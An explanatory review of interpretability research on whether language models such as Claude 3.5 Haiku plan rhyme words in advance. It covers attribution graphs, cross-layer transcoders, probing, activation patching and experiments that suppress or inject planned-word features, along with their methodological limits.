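# Suppressing and injecting planned rhyme words in language-model poetry

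## The question and the tools before March 2025

A rhyming couplet is a pair of verse lines whose final words sound alike. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, write couplets one token at a time, as they do all text. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a character such as a line break. This procedure doesn't require a model to choose an ending before it starts a line. Since March 2025, several research groups have investigated whether models do so anyway. They look for an internal trace of the rhyme word (the word that ends the second line) before that line begins. Then they suppress the trace, or inject a different one, and see how the line changes.

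*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the couplet that later work repeatedly uses. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The word "rabbit" both rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense in a couplet about hunger and a carrot.

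### Improvising or planning the rhyme

A model could produce a rhyming second line by improvising or by planning. If it improvises, it writes a sensible line without representing the ending in advance, then picks a last word that fits both the meaning so far and the sound of the first line. If it plans, it already represents one or more candidate words, such as "rabbit" or "habit", when the first line ends, and it writes the second line to lead to one of them.

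Improvisation can work well because many English rhymes have plenty of words to choose from. *What's the plan?* (2026), a later comparison of several language models, notes that a system with little capacity for planning can handle rhythm and rhyme well enough, and cites several earlier poetry generators that did so with fairly simple tools. Improvisation can fail when a line reaches a slot that no rhyming word fits. For example, if the first line ends with "grab it", a second line that starts "The farmer came and chased him down the" needs a word like "road" or "lane", neither of which rhymes.

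Planning and improvising can both produce a couplet that ends on "rabbit", so the finished couplet can't show which one the model did. A researcher might be able to tell by editing the model at the newline token, which marks the break between the two lines. Suppose the researcher removes whatever represents "rabbit" there and inserts whatever represents "habit". If the model had planned the rhyme, the second line should now end on "habit", and the words before it should change too, because a hunger like a starving habit makes no sense. If the model improvises, there is no "rabbit" at the newline token to remove, and removing something irrelevant should leave the line unchanged.

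In an intermediate case, the newline token might carry the sound of the rhyme but no particular word. Replacing that sound with the one in "light" would then make the line end on "night" or "sight", even though the model had prepared neither word, and the first half of the line might not change. Anyone who checked only the rhyme word would call this planning.

### What happens at each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J-6B, an open model discussed below, has 4,096 numbers per token and 28 layers. Each layer takes the vector at each position as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the latest position into a probability for every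 token in its vocabulary, emits one token, appends it to the text and starts on the next.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network). The MLP works within a single position. Only attention moves information between positions, always from earlier ones to later ones. So when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the word after "starving", any information it could use about carrots and grabbing had arrived through attention.

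This makes the newline token a natural place to look for a plan. Its vector can contain information from the whole first line, and every position in the second line can attend to it, so an edit to the vector affects each later position that does. The only token the model predicts directly from that position is the next one, in this case "His". Any information about "rabbit" in the vector is therefore either not needed for that prediction or a sign that the line's ending already has some influence on its beginning.

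The activations of individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because each neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers address the problem with an auxiliary model called a transcoder. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes it, a transcoder takes the input h to an MLP, computes a vector z = f(Ah + b), and approximates the MLP's output as Cz + d. Here f is an activation function, and A, b, C and d are learned in training. Each entry of z is called a feature. Most features are zero on any given input, and ideally each responds to only one concept. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) differs in that each feature can write to all later layers.

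A person labels a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active and the vocabulary items it directly makes more or less likely. The label "rabbit feature" is therefore someone's summary of examples. The transcoder's imitation is also imperfect, and a model may well represent things for which the transcoder has no feature, so the absence of a rabbit feature is weak evidence that the model isn't planning to use the word "rabbit".

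### Reading a state and changing it

The least invasive operation is probing, which trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's activations without changing the model. A probe could be trained on the activation vectors at the newline after the first line of a few thousand couplets, each labeled with the rhyme that ended the second line. It may learn to predict that rhyme before the model has written any of the second line.

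Suppressing a feature means setting it to zero or a negative value while the model runs. Injecting a feature means switching on one that the prompt did not activate. Both are forms of steering, a term that also covers adding a vector directly to the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues used both on a geography question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They suppressed a group of features for Texas and injected features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the model had reached its original answer by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

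Injection needs more caution than suppression. The researcher chooses the strength, and in the same set of experiments, swaps whose replacement was not a US state needed a stronger injection to work. A strong enough injection can probably make a model produce a word it would never have prepared on its own. A successful injection therefore shows what the rest of the model can respond to. Suppression is closer to a test of what the model was relying on, as long as the researcher doesn't push a feature so far below zero that this itself causes damage.

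Activation patching works without features. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run and puts it at the same place in the other. For couplets, one could replace the carrot poem's newline vector with the one from a poem whose first line ends in "light", then see whether the carrot poem's second line rhymes with "light".

The same experiment shows why a successful probe is weak evidence of planning. A model that improvised completely would choose its rhyme only at the last word, by attending back to "grab it", retrieving the sound and finding a match. Its newline vector would still contain some trace of "grab it", because attention carries many kinds of information forward. A probe could learn that couplets with "grab it" in the first line tend to end on "rabbit" or "habit", and so predict the rhyme well. Patching the newline vector would not change the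 rhyme, because the model never reads it from there.

### Look-ahead in ordinary text

Work on rhyme grew out of an older, more general question about how much a model's state at one token has to do with later tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied a strict form of this question in GPT-J-6B, testing how much of the coming text could be predicted from a single vector at one layer and position. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The vector at "in" has to yield "New", and the question is whether it also contains information about "York".

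Pal and colleagues tried two kinds of linear probe and two kinds of transplant. A transplant is a form of patching that copies the vector from its original run into the final position of an unrelated prompt. If the model then starts to write about New York, the vector must have contained information about New York. In the simpler version, the unrelated prompt was a stock phrase, such as a request to hear more about something. The more elaborate version replaced the phrase with ten artificial token vectors, trained separately for each layer to draw out as much of the coming text as possible.

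The elaborate version was clearly the most accurate. On 1,000 test tokens, its best guess at the token after next matched GPT-J's own output 48.4 per cent of the time. *Future Lens* reports 43.7 and 46.9 per cent for the two tokens after that. A baseline that guesses each token from the one before it, using counts from 900,000 documents, got 20.1 per cent for the token after next. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token is easiest to read from the top layers. Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence, reaching 95 per cent when GPT-J gave its next token a probability of at least 90 per cent.

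These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The test tokens came only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. For the more distant tokens, the transplanted run also received the true tokens in between, so the results can't be attributed to the single vector alone. The simple transplant, which used a stock phrase, scored 20.8 per cent on the token after next, hardly better than counting word pairs. Most of the look-ahead appears only with a tool trained to extract it. Pal and colleagues also went no further than four tokens, whereas "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line.

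Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, propose two explanations for why a model might store information about later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes things that are no use at the current position because they will be useful at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the same things happen to be useful at later positions.

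Researchers can tell these apart by changing how a model is trained. Training lowers the sum of the prediction errors at all positions. What the model computes at position i affects the error at i and, through attention, the error at every later position j. A model can learn to pre-cache only from the corrections that run from a later error back to an earlier computation. Wu and colleagues removed only those corrections, called the result myopic training, and measured how much worse the model became. They named this difference the myopia gap.

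Wu and colleagues checked the method on a task that a small model can't do without pre-caching. The model reads a stream of random numbers x, and at unpredictable moments it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A two-layer transformer does well only if it computes and stores each sine as the number arrives. When the sum was due 30 per cent of the time, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003. Myopic training reached only 1.03, not far from the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero. They also made sure that their probes couldn't compute the sine themselves, a precaution worth copying. There is practically no linear relation between x and sin(10x), so a linear probe that finds the sine must have found it in the model.

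On English text, the gap between ordinary and myopic training nearly disappeared. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million short sequences. Ordinary training ended at a loss of 3.28 and myopic training at 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a version that could use only the current token. By these figures, a model with no incentive to prepare for later tokens keeps about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of this benefit in a model of this size. In the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the largest model. That comparison is less clean because the myopic models started from weights that ordinary training had already shaped.

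None of this is strong evidence against planned rhymes. The losses are averages over sequences of 64 tokens, and very little of that text can have been verse. A planned rhyme also doesn't fit neatly under either hypothesis. If "rabbit" at the newline token helps to produce "His hunger was like a", it is useful immediately as well as at the end of the line, so myopic training need not remove it. How far ahead a model's state holds information also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which came out that September, reports that information about later tokens decayed steadily with distance on one task but stayed comparatively high on another.

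Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked beyond the next few tokens to the whole response. They recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt, then let the model write its answer. They trained small neural-network probes to predict six properties of the answer from those activations: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option the model would pick after explaining itself, whether it would pick correctly, and whether its stance on a factual statement would match the truth. They tested eight models of seven or eight billion parameters, half of them tuned to follow instructions.

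The probes did better than chance on all the classification tasks, and their estimates of length and of reasoning steps correlated with the real values. They still worked, though less accurately, when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. Small probes were enough, with performance levelling off before 128 hidden units on every task and at around 32 for the animals and the multiple-choice answers. Within a model family, probes predicted better on larger models. When Dong and colleagues asked base models how long their answers would be, the models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths.

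Of the tasks here, the animal task is the closest to predicting a rhyme word such as "rabbit" from the newline token. The model reads the first sentence of a story and continues it with one sentence introducing a new animal. Dong and colleagues excluded answers that named the animal in the first two words. The probe predicts which of four animals the model will name, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. But a story that opens beside a pond makes a duck likely, and a probe that detects the pond will predict the duck whether or not the model has already planned to mention one. Some of the data also came from partway through an answer, several tokens before the animal's name, where prediction is presumably easier.

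Dong and colleagues treat a successful probe as sufficient for what they call response planning, though they grant that whether the probed representations influence what the model writes is still an open question. Hanna and Ameisen think this standard for planning is too low. Their counterexample is a model that counts up by twos (0, 2, 4, 6). A probe could probably recover many of the coming numbers, even though adding two requires no planning. They also cite earlier evidence that probes recover information that a model doesn't use.

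This criticism applies less to Pal and colleagues, who never mentioned planning and did intervene on the model. Their transplants show that a vector can drive a different run with a prompt trained for the purpose, but not that the original run used the vector that way.

Hanna and Ameisen want evidence that an internal representation causes a later word and that the words leading up to it also depend on that representation. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would still follow "Texas", so the example fails the second condition. Testing both conditions in a couplet means changing the planned rhyme word at the line break and then reading the whole second line. Lindsey and colleagues did this before reporting that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans its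 rhymes.

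## March 2025: how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose “rabbit”

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before Claude 3.5 Haiku had written any of the second line. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers write that they had set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes. They thought two separate routes would meet at the rhyme word, one favouring words that made sense after "His hunger was like a starving" and the other favouring words that rhymed with "grab it".

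The researchers found these features with an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published the same day, explains how to build one. The method replaces the model's hard-to-read parts with features, then calculates, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.

### Replacing the MLPs with features

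The parts they swap out are the MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes their place. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Here E(ℓ) is a learned matrix called the encoder. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

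ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Each D is a learned decoder matrix. Training lowers the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it mostly reduces the number of CLT features active at once.

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and Anthropic trained it on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 features are active on a given token, fewer than one in 100,000. The CLT is far from a perfect copy, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent according to Ameisen and colleagues.

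Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs much shorter. Models often repeat or amplify the same information across successive layers, and ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, represent each repetition as a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these Copenhagen features into features at the first layer.

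The whole model can run with the CLT in place of its MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts where that model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The version with the CLT agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next and accumulate.

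To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between the CLT's output and the real MLP output at each token and layer, and add that difference back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which can influence other nodes but whose own values the graph doesn't explain. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (how much each attention head draws on each earlier token) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors, keeping both at their values from the original run.

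With these changes, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku on that prompt. As the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the match is exact because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss. A much worse CLT would also match exactly, with larger error nodes, so the match doesn't show that the transcoders are accurate.

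### The weight of an edge

Freezing the attention patterns and the denominators makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. A graph has four kinds of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, error nodes, and candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. To get w, Ameisen and colleagues add up every linear path from what s writes to what t reads. Some paths go straight up the residual stream at one position. Others pass through attention heads, and each head multiplies the signal by the attention it pays to the source token and by a fixed matrix of its own. Paths that go through another feature don't count towards this edge, because they have edges of their own.

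A feature's total input, before JumpReLU, is the sum of its incoming edges. An example with three features and invented numbers shows how this works.

| From | To | Source activation | Connection strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it" sound | "rabbit" at the newline token | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "rabbit" at the newline token | say "rabbit" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "it" sound | say "rabbit" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

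The "rabbit" feature gets an input of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If its threshold is 1, it becomes active with a value of 2. At the end of the second line, the say "rabbit" feature gets 3 from the "rabbit" feature and 1 directly from the sound feature, for a total of 4, so three quarters of its input comes through the planned word. If its threshold is 2, it becomes active too. Setting the "rabbit" feature to zero would reduce the say "rabbit" feature's input to 1, which is below its threshold, so it would switch off. In a model that improvised, the say "rabbit" feature would depend on the direct edge from the sound feature and on edges from words such as "hunger" and "starving".

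The connection strength w of 1.5 depends on an attention value that the graph takes as given. Suppose the "rabbit" signal reaches the end of the line through a single attention head, which would pass it on with a strength of 3 at full attention. If the head gives the newline token an attention of 0.5, w is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the attention were only 0.1, w would be 0.3 and the edge would shrink from 3 to 0.6.

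### Making the graph readable

A graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

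B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the invented example, the say "rabbit" feature stands in for the output. The "rabbit" feature has an influence of 0.75 on it, and the sound feature has a total influence of 1, with 0.25 direct and 0.75 through "rabbit". In a real graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that account for about 80 per cent of it. Among those nodes, they then keep the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

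Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. After labelling the features, the researchers group those with similar roles on the prompt into "supernodes", such as the "rabbit" box in the published diagram. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual labour.

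Grouping features by hand gives researchers much freedom, so a tidy diagram partly reflects their choices. Lindsey and colleagues limited this freedom somewhat by choosing the labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features. But they also pruned the published graphs an extra time, tagging nodes of interest so that they would be kept. A node may therefore appear in a published graph without having been among the most influential.

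### The graph for "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot, and took the most likely token at each step. They then computed the graph for the final step, when the model had written "His hunger was like a starving" and was about to write "rabbit".

At the bottom of the graph, features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with an "eet", "it" or "et" sound. These sound features activate features on the newline token for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features have positive edges to features active on "starving" that promote saying "rabbit", and those raise the probability of "rabbit" as the next token.

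The full graph also contains groups of features for earlier sounds in the candidate words, such as one for words with an "ab" sound like the one in "grab". This makes sense, since "rabbit" rhymes with both words of "grab it" and most words that end in "it" don't. A feature in the late layers, active just before "rabbit", makes that word less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see features like this and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

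The planned-word features seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads "rabbit" or "habit" in a text. This makes their labels easier to trust, because anyone can check them against passages that contain the word. The edges into both sets of features come from the features for the rhyming sound, which suggests that rhyme activates them. A "rabbit" feature might also be active after a line about a carrot simply because carrots and rabbits often appear together, but the "habit" features are much harder to explain this way, because habits have no particular connection with carrots.

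Lindsey and colleagues believe that the model uses both the sound and the meaning of the line to arrive at its candidate words. The simplified graph traces the candidates back only to the sound of "it", so the graph doesn't show how the mention of a carrot contributed to making "rabbit" one of them.

The model stored its planned word on a line break, and Lindsey and colleagues noticed that it often kept important information on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation in unrelated prompts too. When a user asked for something harmful, for example, features for harmful requests were often active on the line breaks after the request. The line break in the poem could therefore be a convenient place to keep information about the poem so far, rather than a special place for planning rhymes.

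This evidence counts against pure improvisation on this couplet, but it doesn't show that the newline route is the only one. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined, and a model could prepare a rhyme word in advance and also compute one at the end of the line.

### The graph for "like"

To find out whether the planned word also affected the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues computed another graph, this time for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

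The same "rabbit" features at the newline token appear in this graph. They promote what the researchers call comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and make "like" more probable. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as the model working backwards from its target. A line ending on "rabbit" has to connect hunger with a rabbit, and a comparison is an easy way to do that. The model could end on "habit" without a comparison, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

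This is the more important of the two graphs because it bears on backward planning, which Hanna and Ameisen require in addition to forward planning. Its interpretation is also more debatable. English is full of comparisons with animals, so a model could learn that the idea of a rabbit makes "like a" more likely without working out how the line should end. The edge from "rabbit" to the comparison features would look the same either way. Perhaps this difference matters less than it seems, since a model that consistently used such associations to steer its lines towards a stored word would be doing much of what people mean by planning. But a single edge before a single word isn't enough to show that the model does this consistently, and "like" is an easier case than a word such as "starving", which has to fit both the hunger and the rabbit.

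### How often this happens

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the CLT may have had no features for the words the model was planning, or the model may not have been planning. The graphs don't show which explanation is right. The true rate of planning could be higher than one half if the CLT missed planning in some poems, or lower if the planned-word features had little effect on the line in some of the poems that had them.

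The success rate of the method as a whole is lower still. The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including prompts that weren't for poems. They published the cases that worked, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample. One good example, such as the carrot couplet, is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not that the model typically writes verse this way, let alone that language models in general do.

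The researchers originally expected to find improvisation, so they can hardly have picked the features to confirm a belief in planning. That helps their case a little, but it doesn't address selective publication, because a surprising result is at least as likely to be published as an expected one.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't recompute the "rabbit" graph because the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public, but they can compute the same kind of graph for other models. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with Decode Research, released a library for this, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Training the CLT takes the most compute, though the amount is modest for a small model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take about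 210 hours on a single high-end processor.

### What frozen attention hides

The "rabbit" graph shows that information moved from the newline token to "starving", but not why it moved. In the invented example, the unexplained part would be the attention of 0.5, which the graph copies from the original run.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The model probably finds the name by looking for a word that came after an earlier "Aunt", but the graph shows only an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". In a similar failure on a multiple-choice question, the graph begins with the letter of the correct answer and omits the step in which the model recognised that the answer was correct. They say they have found many cases in which this limitation made their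 graphs essentially useless.

For a couplet, the graph doesn't explain how the model times the rhyme. The "rabbit" features at the newline token are available to every position in the second line, but they promote a comparison at "was" and the word "rabbit" itself at "starving". The model needs some signal that the rhyme should come after six words. Some of that information may well be in which tokens the attention heads attend to at each step, which the graph doesn't show. Later studies of open models looked directly at the attention heads that carry the rhyme information.

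By default, a graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it also leaves out suppressed features. If one feature had suppressed another that represented a candidate ending, the graph would show neither that ending nor why it was rejected.

### Why a graph is a hypothesis

The graph describes the local replacement model, which is built to match the real model on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point. The approximation is correct at that point but may diverge from the curve elsewhere. Removing the "rabbit" features moves away from that point, so the local replacement model may no longer match the real one.

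The replacement model can be wrong in several ways even when its output is right. For example, the CLT may skip steps that the real model takes. On the Copenhagen prompt, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two sets reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's shorter graph showed none of this. If the real model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read because it misrepresents the mechanism.

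*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that reproducing MLP outputs more accurately does not guarantee that the whole model will behave more like the original. The paper compares transcoders with replacements that use a small number of the model's own neurons. The transcoders' accuracy on MLP outputs fell between that of two neuron-based versions. But once they replaced the MLPs, the model's next-token probabilities were substantially further from the original than with any of the neuron-based versions. The comparison doesn't cover Claude 3.5 Haiku or its CLT, so it doesn't show how large the problem is for the "rabbit" graph.

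Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap between their 18-layer model and its local replacement by changing a feature in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. In another test, on 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and checked whether the graph predicted which other features would change most. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough for the graphs to be useful in choosing what to test next, but too low to rely on a particular edge without testing it. The path from "it" to "rabbit" has several edges in a row, and an error in any of them would make the account wrong.

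The graph's predictions have to be tested on the real model, and some tests are much weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature with the attention patterns frozen, its direct effect on the next feature will almost certainly agree with the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. Confirming in this way that the sound features activate the "rabbit" features would prove very little. The informative results are further along, where the real model's behavior can differ from the graph's prediction, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in what the model writes. For the couplet, the test is whether suppressing "rabbit" at the newline token also removes "like".

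## March 2025: suppressing the planned word and injecting another

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline token, Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suits "habit", the other candidate in the graph. In the same series of experiments on the real model, they also injected new words and sounds at the newline token, moved the intervention to other tokens, let the model rewrite the whole line, and tried two injections on 25 more poems. The results are good evidence that the model's state at the newline token affects how the line ends. It is harder to tell how much they show about what the model does without intervention, partly because the researchers didn't report how strong their injections were.

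### How the researchers change a feature

To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues clamp it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. The CLT reproduces the model's computation imperfectly, so zeroing its "rabbit" features probably leaves part of the model's own representation of "rabbit" in place, and a negative value helps to cancel the remainder. In several examples, Ameisen and colleagues use a factor of −1, which turns an activation of 2 into −2.

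Each CLT feature writes to many layers, so subtracting "rabbit" at one layer after another while the model ran as usual would risk counting the feature's effect twice, because the higher layers would already be reacting to the subtraction lower down. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and, within it, keep every MLP's output as it was in the original run, apart from what the changed feature adds or takes away. Above the range, the MLPs respond to the change normally. The researchers also keep the attention patterns from the original run, so the change can't alter which tokens the model attends to.

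This makes some results certain before anyone runs the experiment. In the invented graph above, the say "rabbit" feature had an input of 4, 3 from the "rabbit" feature at the newline token and 1 from the sound. Changing the "rabbit" feature from 2 to −2 turns the 3 into −3, so the input falls to −2. If the say "rabbit" feature lies inside the patched range, a researcher will measure exactly this fall, even if the real model chose "rabbit" mainly in some other way.

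Above the range, the graph's predictions can fail. Lindsey and colleagues write that mechanisms the graph missed may outweigh the predicted effect, or that a chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the model.

The choice of range also affects the size of the result. Ameisen and colleagues show this with an 18-layer model that has to complete an abbreviation for "The National Digital Analytics Group". As they extend the range upwards, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features levels off before layer 13 and then shrinks. By then the range includes the features through which "Analytics" acts, and constrained patching keeps their output at its old value. For each group of features in this example, they picked the range with the largest effect on the output. That is a sensible way to find where a feature acts, but the resulting effects may not be typical.

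### Changing the plan at the line break

In their first experiments on the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues kept the text fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving" and changed only features at the newline token. They suppressed the features for the candidate words and the rhyming sound, injected features for other words and sounds, and charted how the probability of the rhyme word changed. They concluded that these features strongly influence how the line ends.

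Because the words before the ending are fixed, the experiment tests only forward planning and can't show whether the model would have written those words differently. It is still a fairly demanding test. The phrase "like a starving" suggests an animal or a person regardless of what the newline token contains, so a change at that token has to outweigh the influence of the line's own words.

The word interventions and the sound interventions test different things. In the graph, the sound features feed into the candidate-word features, so both kinds of intervention should change the ending. But changing the sound would also change the ending in a model that stored only the rhyming sound, so the sound interventions can't show that the model had planned a particular word.

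### Moving the intervention from token to token

If the model stores its plan at the newline token, the same intervention should fail elsewhere. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, then measured the probability of the model predicting a different rhyme word. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it had the same role as "rabbit" in this one. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. The intervention had an effect only at the newline token. By this test, the newline token is the planning site, the position where changing the stored plan changes the rhyme word.

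The lack of an effect at later tokens is perhaps more surprising than the effect at the newline token. A feature injected at "starving" can act on the next word directly, but attention has to carry anything injected at the newline token to the end of the line. If the "green" feature simply raised the probability of writing "green" next, injecting it at "starving" should have worked best.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, explains why it matters where an intervention works. An intervention that works at a single token is evidence of planning if that token is the newline and the features active there represent the coming word. If the token is right before the line's ending, the model may still be improvising, because the intervention may just be biasing the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to meet both conditions for planning, but in the small open models Jacopin tested, the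 intervention worked only at the end of the prompt.

The sweep may have a flaw. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline token. If the researchers scaled the suppression to each feature's value at the token they were steering, it had no effect at the other tokens, because any multiple of zero is zero. The original plan would then have been suppressed only when they injected "green" at the newline token, and left in place when they injected it anywhere else. A cleaner version would suppress "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token every time and move only the injection. The flaw may not matter much in practice, since Lindsey and colleagues describe their later test on 25 poems as injection alone, and there "green" usually worked without suppression.

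A reviewer of an earlier version of Jacopin's paper raised the broader objection that a sweep may find where an intervention has the most effect, which need not be where the model commits to a rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku often keeps important information on line breaks, so later tokens may attend to the newline token for many reasons. The model could already make part of the choice at "it", in a form that the "green" feature doesn't affect. If the researchers also froze the attention patterns here, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their experiments, that would sharpen the contrast between positions, because a feature injected at a token that later positions barely attend to couldn't attract more attention. The sweep is good evidence that the model reads its ending from the newline token, but weaker evidence that it chooses the ending there.

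Lindsey and colleagues ran the sweep on one poem. Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the sweep end to end, since the model and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are proprietary.

### The words before the ending

The result for "like" is the first direct evidence of backward planning. It supports the graph, in which the "rabbit" features at the newline token make a comparison more likely. But it doesn't show whether the model was writing towards "habit" once "rabbit" was suppressed. With nothing favouring a comparison, the model might have chosen the most common continuation of "His hunger was", which happens to suit "habit" and many other endings. Suppressing "habit" as well would help to separate these explanations. If the new transition stayed the same, "habit" probably had little to do with it.

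Changing one word also shows little about the line as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues therefore repeated their interventions at the newline token and let the model write the entire second line. They took 500 samples for each experiment to estimate how often each rhyme word came up, and published example lines for the most likely ones. They found that the model restructured its line to reach an ending that matched the intervention. Anthropic reports in its summary for general readers that subtracting "rabbit" led to a line ending in "habit", and that injecting "green" led to a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

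Five hundred samples are enough to estimate each probability to within about four percentage points. But all of them continue the same first line, so they don't show how often the interventions would work on other poems.

The switch to "habit" is the most convincing of these results because the graph had already shown it as the other candidate. The researchers therefore had a specific reason to expect it before they suppressed "rabbit". Suppression can also produce odd substitutes, as Ameisen and colleagues found when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. After they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. That answer is consistent with the model adding the last digits separately, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the final 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91. They warn against reading too much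 into such numbers.

"Green" makes no sense after "His hunger was like a starving", but when the model wrote the whole line with "green" injected, it chose words that led up to "green". This is hard to explain if the injection only forces a word into the last position.

Injecting "green" might change the poem's subject rather than the planned rhyme word. The model might write about a garden, for example, and use "green" because gardens are green. In that case the word could appear anywhere in the line, often near the beginning, whereas a planned rhyme word should appear at the end. Measuring how often the injected word ends the line, preferably across many poems, would help distinguish the two explanations.

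### Twenty-five other poems

Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" and "green". In 70 per cent of cases, the model ended its line with the injected word. They published the lines for four of the poems as examples of success.

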